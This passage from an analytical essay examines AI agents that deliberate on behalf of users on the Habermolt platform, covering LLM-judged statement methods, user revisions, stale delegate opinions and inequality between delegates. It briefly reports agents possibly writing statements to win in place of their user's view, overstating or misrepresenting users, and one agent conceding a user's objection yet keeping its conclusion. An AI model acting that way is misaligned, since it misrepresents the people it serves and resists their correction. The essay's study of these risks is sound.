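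The comparison is suggestive at best. It includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users chose whether to be interviewed. Those who did may have had stronger or more unusual views, or picked topics on which people differ more. The variety of the opinions also doesn't show whether they are accurate, since users may actually agree. A better test would have an agent write one opinion from memory and another after interviewing the same user on the topic, then show the user both.

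Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more like the other agents' opinions, with a correlation of 0.15. But even the longer memories may have contained little information. The team calls a memory "substantial" if it has at least 200 characters, which is about two sentences. No agent can derive someone's position on safety governance from two sentences about their general values. Asking users about the topic seems more promising than collecting more general information, although each interview takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

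### Ten ways to produce a group statement

An agent that both writes and ranks statements is supposed to express its user's view, but it may instead write whatever is likely to win. To see whether this did any harm, the team compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations. In some of those methods, one language model read all the opinions and wrote a statement. In others, agents ranked statements that a central model had written.

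Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For each agent, they decided whether its profile and opinion fitted a method's statement better than a basic one written by a single model. They also rated how specific each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something that reads like drafted legislation. Six of the methods show the pattern:

| Method | Preferred to the basic statement (GPT) | Preferred to the basic statement (Claude) | Specificity (GPT) | Specificity (Claude) |
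|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt: agents write and rank, Schulze count | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| The same rankings, Bradley–Terry count | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, basic instructions | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| The most disagreeable of the agents' drafts | 13% | 11% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

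Both judges found Habermolt's own method the most representative, so letting agents write their own candidate statements doesn't seem to have been a disadvantage. The counting rule mattered less than who wrote the statements, since applying the Bradley–Terry model to the same rankings gave similar results.

*Habermolt* concludes that representative statements tend to be vague, because naming an institution or a deadline loses some people's support. The evidence for this differs greatly between the two judges. With GPT-5.4 mini as judge, the specific statement lost to the basic one about three times in four. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, it won 87% of the time, only slightly less often than Habermolt's, and was much more specific. By Claude's scores, a council would give up very little by asking for a concrete proposal.

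Both judges compared statements with the agents' profiles and opinions because they had no access to what the users themselves thought. If an agent had misrepresented its user's views, a statement that matched the error could still score well. Having users rate a few of the statements would show which judge was more accurate.

### Corrections and changes of mind

Users can edit everything their agents produce, and the platform recalculates the result after each edit. It also emails users each week about the agent action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted or may never have checked it.

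The few people who explained what was wrong often wanted to soften a claim. One changed "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. The agents' instructions forbade hedging, which may have caused some of this overstatement. Other users added a position that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language.

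Asking the agent to rewrite an opinion didn't always help. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. Of 12 exchanges in which a user asked for a rewrite, nine ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had added substantial text by hand.

The platform can't distinguish a revision that corrects an error from one that records a change of mind, because both leave the same edit in the record. If the user who replaced "essential" with "supporting" had never thought AI was essential, the agent was wrong from the start, and so was every group result that relied on its opinion. If the user did think so but reconsidered after reading the group statement, the earlier results were accurate at the time, and the edit is evidence that the user's opinion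 changed.

*Habermolt* proposes asking users which of the two happened. This is an easy improvement, but people can misremember their earlier views, as the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment did. Keeping the original interview would help, because the platform could compare the edit with what the user said at the time. Even confirming that a user changed their mind would not show why. They might have learned something from the deliberation, read the news or grown older.

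Editing the memory changes only what the agent writes in future. Its existing opinions on similar questions stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one. Agents have about 15 opinions each on average, so correcting them could take longer than writing one opinion by hand would have. The most active agents save their users the most time at first, but they also leave them the most opinions to correct.

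Outdated delegates can therefore keep a majority on record after users' opinions have changed. Suppose the agents of 100 people favour a proposal 55 to 45. Twenty of the supporters then change their minds, so the people themselves now oppose it 65 to 35. If about 9% of those 20, or two people, update their agents, the record shows 53 to 47 in favour and the proposal still passes. At least six of the 20 would have to update their agents for the record to show a majority against.

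The 9% is an illustration based on Habermolt's eight in 91. That figure covers revisions of every kind, and people who have changed their minds might be more likely to make one, or less likely if they have forgotten that the agent exists. Old votes cause a similar problem in Polis, but each vote applies to only one statement, whereas an agent with an outdated memory can keep producing new opinions in deliberations its user has never heard of.

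Asking everyone to confirm their agent's position before a binding count would remove most of the error. But if the count included only those who replied, it would again favour people with time to spare. It would be less work to ask a random sample of users directly and compare their answers with their agents' positions. In the example, a sample of 40 would contain about 14 supporters, compared with the 21 expected from the record. The organiser would then know that the record was out of date, but not which agents to correct.

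Users who send a delegate also don't hear the reasons that might have changed their minds, unless they read the results. A delegate could try to predict how its user would have responded. Jarrett and colleagues' definition seems to require this, because the result of someone's own participation includes whatever they would have learned by taking part. But such a delegate might vote for a plan that its user still opposes, and its prediction would be the user's only evidence that a good discussion would have persuaded them. Choosing between initial and final preferences is harder here because the user has never held the final ones.

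### Unequal delegates

Even if every delegate has one vote, some may be better at getting results. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes unequal access to agents from differences in their quality and number.

Bargaining experiments give some evidence about how an agent's quality affects outcomes. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models negotiated purchases for buyers and sellers. Buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally strong. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated negotiations between companies in a supply chain and found that the more capable of two models from the same developer gained more whether it was buying or selling, mainly because it held out longer. When the models came from different developers, capability alone did not determine which one gained more.

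*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents that negotiated alone with agents whose users took part, across seven negotiation games. Agents earned an average of 13.7% more when their users took part, and 7.0% more when users were consulted only at the start. Users who were present but contributed nothing made no difference. If the same is true of deliberation, people with time to brief their delegates will do better than people without it, and delegation will reproduce some of the inequality it was meant to overcome.

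These results may not carry over directly, because in bargaining one side's gain is often the other's loss and holding out can win better terms. On Habermolt, a stronger model gets no more votes than a weaker one, but it could write more attractive statements and so have more power over the agenda. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen members of a group better delegates and measuring how close the final statement comes to each person's own view.

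The number of agents each person runs would affect the result more directly. Suppose nine people's agents are split five to four. If someone on the losing side sets up two more, that side wins six to five. Checking identities and counting only one ranking per person would prevent this, but a person might still use extra agents to submit large numbers of opinions and candidate statements. The organiser would have to limit these submissions separately.

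*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two other proposals: giving everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. A basic public delegate seems suitable for a council consultation. Matching agents by ability would not work there, because the whole community has to reach one decision. The paper adds that agents could reduce existing inequalities, such as online platforms' power over their users.

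Some evidence suggests that delegation can benefit a whole group. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let people in multi-party negotiations use the same AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The delegate produced the largest total gains because people often changed or ignored suggestions from the adviser and the coach. Ignoring good suggestions is a mistake in a game with fixed payoffs, but in politics the ability to change or ignore them could be a useful safeguard. A person may reject a proposal because it conflicts with something the software has no information about.

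### Can an AI agent be a partner in deliberation?

In a workshop draft, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, the political theorist Lowry Pressly (2026) argues that a chatbot would be an unsuitable partner in democratic deliberation even if it were publicly owned, free to everyone, and at least as good at arguing as any person. He thinks partners in deliberation must have equal standing. Citizens have to live under the laws they make together, can hold each other to account, and could have been born in each other's position. None of this is true of software, which people can also switch off when they dislike what it tells them.

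His second argument is that people who get used to a patient and well-informed machine may find other citizens slow and irritating. They may also lose practice in judging arguments and tolerating people who argue badly. He thinks even an unproductive discussion has value, because it reminds people that they have to share a society with those they disagree with.

One reply is that a delegate speaks for a citizen who does live under the law, as a lawyer speaks for a client, and so isn't itself a partner. This answers part of the first argument, provided that the citizen knows what the delegate has said and can withdraw it. Habermolt's users can check and withdraw what their delegates say, but they rarely do. A delegate also faces no penalty for misrepresenting its user, whereas a lawyer who misrepresents a client can lose the right to practise. Pressly's draft is about citizens who talk with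 machines. His second argument seems even stronger when citizens send machines to talk with one another, because the citizens then don't meet anyone.

Pressly considers the objection that people could use AI just to practise, like a tennis player hitting a ball against a wall, and answers that practice also shapes what people expect from a real opponent. He accepts that AI moderators have made participants more tolerant of opposing views, but doubts that this tolerance extends to the people who hold those views when no software has reworded what they say. The doubt is reasonable, but it's equally uncertain whether his own evidence extends to deliberation, since much of it comes from other activities, such as students writing essays with a language model. He describes the dangers as plausible rather than catastrophic.

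The harm a delegate does to democracy also depends on what its user would have done without it. A carer who can never attend an evening meeting loses no contact with other citizens by sending an agent, and may gain some influence, but someone who used to attend and now sends an agent loses the contact that Pressly values. To test whether delegates reduce attendance, a council could offer them to a randomly chosen half of its residents and count how many people from each half still came to its meetings.
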